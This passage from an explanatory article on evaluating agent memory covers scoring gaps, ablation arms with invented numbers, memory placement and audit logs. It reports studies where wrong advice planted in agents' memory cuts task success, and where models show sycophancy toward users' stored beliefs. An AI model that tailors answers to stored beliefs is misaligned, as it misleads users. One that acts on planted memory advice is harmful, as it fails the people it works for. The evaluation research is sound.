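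MemAudit measures completeness better than it measures accuracy. Suppose a store contains 20 claims about a user who has 31 traits, and 12 of the claims are correct. The store covers 39% of the traits, and 40% of its claims are false. The recovery score reflects the coverage, but the main results include no separate score for false claims. A store could gain ten invented traits without losing points, as long as the reader still found the true ones. To measure how many claims are false, an evaluator has to check a sample of the notes against the transcripts, as the annotators did with the customer-service lessons described earlier.

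It is also unclear how much of the score comes from guessing. The reader scored zero with an empty store, probably because it returned nothing. With a full store, a vague reconstruction such as "prefers clear explanations" might fit many users and earn partial credit. Giving the reader another user's store would show how many points such guesses earn.

### Five versions of one memory

Comparing a saved note with an empty memory can show that the note helps, but not why. Suppose a coding agent has finished a long session on a project and saved a 300-word note. An evaluator gives the agent 100 new tasks from the same project and runs each task ten times, each time in a fresh session with read-only memory. The test has five arms, which differ only in the text in memory. The numbers in both tables are invented.

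| Arm | Text in memory | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 50 |
| B | 300 words about an unrelated project | 47 |
| C | Raw transcript of the earlier session | 62 |
| D | The agent's own note | 58 |
| E | A 300-word note by another model, from the same transcript | 65 |

Each difference between arms estimates something, but none isolates a single cause.

| Difference | Points | What it estimates | What it leaves mixed together |
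|---|---|---|---|
| D − A | +8 | The total effect of loading the agent's note | Content, length and form |
| B − A | −3 | The effect of extra text with no useful content | Added length and distraction by the other project |
| D − B | +11 | The effect of relevant content | Correct facts, mistaken rules, and any harm peculiar to the unrelated text |
| D − C | −4 | The effect of replacing the transcript with the note | Lost detail, new errors, shorter text and a more instructive tone |
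| E − D | +7 | The effect of changing the writer | Accuracy, choice of detail and style |

The other model wrote its note from the first agent's transcript, so E − D measures only the difference in how the two models write notes. If the other model had done the original session too, E − D would also depend on how well it worked on the project. Even with this design, one good note doesn't show that a model writes good notes in general. Testing that requires both models to write notes on several independent sessions.

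Some of these differences could also be due to chance. With ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 2.2 points from variation between attempts alone. The 3-point loss from unrelated text is therefore weak evidence of distraction, while the 11-point gain from relevant content is much harder to attribute to chance.

The unrelated text matches the two notes in length, but the transcript could be fifty times as long. Separating the effect of the transcript's length from that of its content would require another arm, with an equally long transcript from a different project. The evaluator should also measure how much text reaches the model in each arm. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), on the working memory of coding agents, warns against assuming that arms with the same limit receive the same amount of text. Under a limit of 2,000 tokens,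 one arm might receive 400 tokens and another 1,900.

Sometimes even unrelated text is too weak a control. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests whether a user's passing remark, such as one about anxiety or numbers, makes an assistant leave important information out of later answers. The assistants wrote their own notes after a chat that contained the remark. With Gemini, omissions were 14 percentage points higher than with no memory, but only 3 points higher than with notes from the same chat without the remark, a difference that could be chance. Most of Gemini's increase therefore came from having notes on any earlier chat. With DeepSeek, omissions were 7 points higher than with no memory and 8 points higher than with notes from the chat without the remark, so the remark itself seems to explain the effect. An evaluator who suspects one event in a session should remove that event, let the agent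 write a new note, and compare the two notes.

### A sixth arm that keeps writing

In another arm, F, the agent starts with its own note and continues to write as it works through the 100 tasks. The evaluator does ten complete runs, each from the same starting note, and the agent solves 66% of tasks on average. That is 8 points higher than in arm D, where the note is frozen. The difference, F − D, estimates the effect of continued writing only if both arms have the same starting memory, tasks and task order.

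Starting memory is easy to get wrong because live-memory runs often begin with an empty store. Suppose arm F had started empty and averaged 54%. It would have scored 4 points above arm A, which also started empty, but F − D would be −4 points, making continued writing seem harmful. If the tasks also differed, F − D would include any difference in difficulty.

The reason to match the task order is less obvious, because an agent with a frozen store has the same memory for every task. In the live arm, the order determines how much the agent has written before each task. Using the same order in both arms lets the evaluator compare them task by task and see when their results start to differ. It also helps the evaluator check the set-up. Both arms start the first task with identical memory, so a clear gap on that task, over enough runs, means that something other than memory differs between them.

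The files and applications the agent works with need the same treatment. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for persistent assistants, both the memory store and the state of the user's applications carry over to the next session. If an assistant deletes a calendar entry by mistake, a later task may fail because the entry is gone, however good the assistant's notes are. Carrying over both is realistic and suits a test of the whole product. But if the frozen arm restores the applications before each task and the live arm doesn't, F − D also includes the damage the agent has done to the applications.

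A matched task order can still favour memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) runs 500 programming tasks in one fixed order, four times for each configuration. The order is designed to put tasks that might teach something useful before related tasks in other projects, and does so for 55 of the 66 pairs the researchers identified in advance. This compares memory systems fairly and gives lessons a chance to transfer, but users' work doesn't arrive in such a helpful order, so the gain from memory could be smaller in practice.

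### How memory reaches the model

The arms so far differ in what the memory contains, but how a system delivers it can also matter. Hagar's software for auditing agents separates four choices: which records exist, which ones the system retrieves, how it turns them into text, and where that text goes. A memory can appear in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first), in a hidden message before the user's question, in a file, or through a tool the agent has to call.

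*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) tested whether it matters where a memory is placed. On each of 231 tasks, web-browsing agents received a short memory containing plausible but wrong advice. When the memory was in the system prompt, success fell by 9.5, 21.2 and 10.8 percentage points in three open-weight models. When the same text was at the bottom of each page description, success fell by 10.0, 20.8 and 10.4 points, a difference of one task for each model. Memories from other tasks on the same site changed success by at most 2.6 points, so the harm came from the wrong advice and not from the extra text. The researchers conclude that it doesn't matter how memory arrives, even as a tool output, but they compared only two positions.

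The results of a preregistered study from October 2026 appear to conflict with this. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that suit a user's stored beliefs. With Qwen3.7-Max, the failure rate was 50.0% when the model received its memories verbatim and 36.1% when the researchers' system processed them first. However, the system changed which memories the model received as well as how they were presented. It removed those it classified as unsuitable for the question, then grouped the rest under headings that explained how to use them.

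Liu and Ding also tested presentation separately, by putting two different sets of headings over the same selected memories. Across four tasks with 300 questions each, none of nine comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In another experiment, they kept the wording fixed and selected memories more strictly. The rate at which memories from one part of a user's life intruded on another fell from 42.5% to 25.0%. The two studies are compatible because moving or relabelling the same text made little difference, while removing some of it made a large one.

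How memory is presented can still matter in other circumstances. Chen, Bai and Yuille put a warning in front of one model's memory, telling it to verify before acting. This reduced the harm from wrong advice by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of correct advice by 11.0 points. In the tests with rules mentioned in passing, Liu and colleagues added a step that picked out standing rules from the retrieved text and showed them at the top. The share of scenarios in which the model applied the rule rose from 52.6% to 94.7%, while using the same step to write a general summary gave only 40.0%. Results from 20 scenarios are imprecise, as the unchanged system had scored 35% in an earlier run, but the gain is far larger than that variation. The gain isn't purely an effect of position, because a model also had to decide which remarks were rules.

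A likely explanation is that prominence helps when a model would otherwise overlook a memory. The rule about endpoints was one remark among ten blocks of text. The wrong advice in the web-browsing experiments was already short and conspicuous, so moving it was unlikely to make the models notice it more. On a related set of tasks, the models followed such advice at the first step about two thirds of the time.

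An evaluator who wants to predict how a product will behave should deliver memory exactly as the product does. To explain an effect, the evaluator should change one aspect of delivery at a time, which can be difficult. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) points out that a tool result differs from ordinary text in its role, its format and often its position, so any of these could be the reason a model believes a claim more readily when it comes from a tool.

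### Records that let others interpret a result

Readers can't tell from scores alone what was in memory when the agent answered, or which part of it the agent saw. To show this, the evaluator needs to keep and share three kinds of record.

- **Every write.** The log should give the text before and after each change, the time, the task and the process that made the change. It has to include deletions, merges and any rewriting in the background between sessions.
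- **Every retrieval.** The log should contain the query, the records that the search returned, and the exact text that reached the model, with its position. Hagar's software logs these steps and also saves the complete context before each call to the model.
- **A snapshot at each scored item.** The harness should copy the store just before the agent reads it, along with the search index and any importance weights, because reading can change these.

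Suppose an agent's success drops after the fortieth task of a live-memory run. Another team can use the snapshots to repeat the next task twice, once with the store from before the latest write and once with the store from after it. If only the newer store leads to failure, the team can check the write log to see which entries changed. If the store contained the right information all along, they can check the retrieval log to see whether the model ever received it.

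On one task for the chemistry agent *Magnolia*, both runs of one model with memory passed 12 of 13 checks and failed the same one, which was for a fixed random seed. The developers looked in the memory store and found that the entry for this task didn't mention the seed. From the score alone, they could just as reasonably have suspected that the model had ignored its memory.

The evaluator also needs to record which version of the model the provider served, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Measure Before You Manage* acknowledges that its experiments didn't fix the model version and that the history of requests and interventions is incomplete. Another team could therefore follow the same procedure, get a different result, and be unable to tell whether the memory system or the model was responsible.
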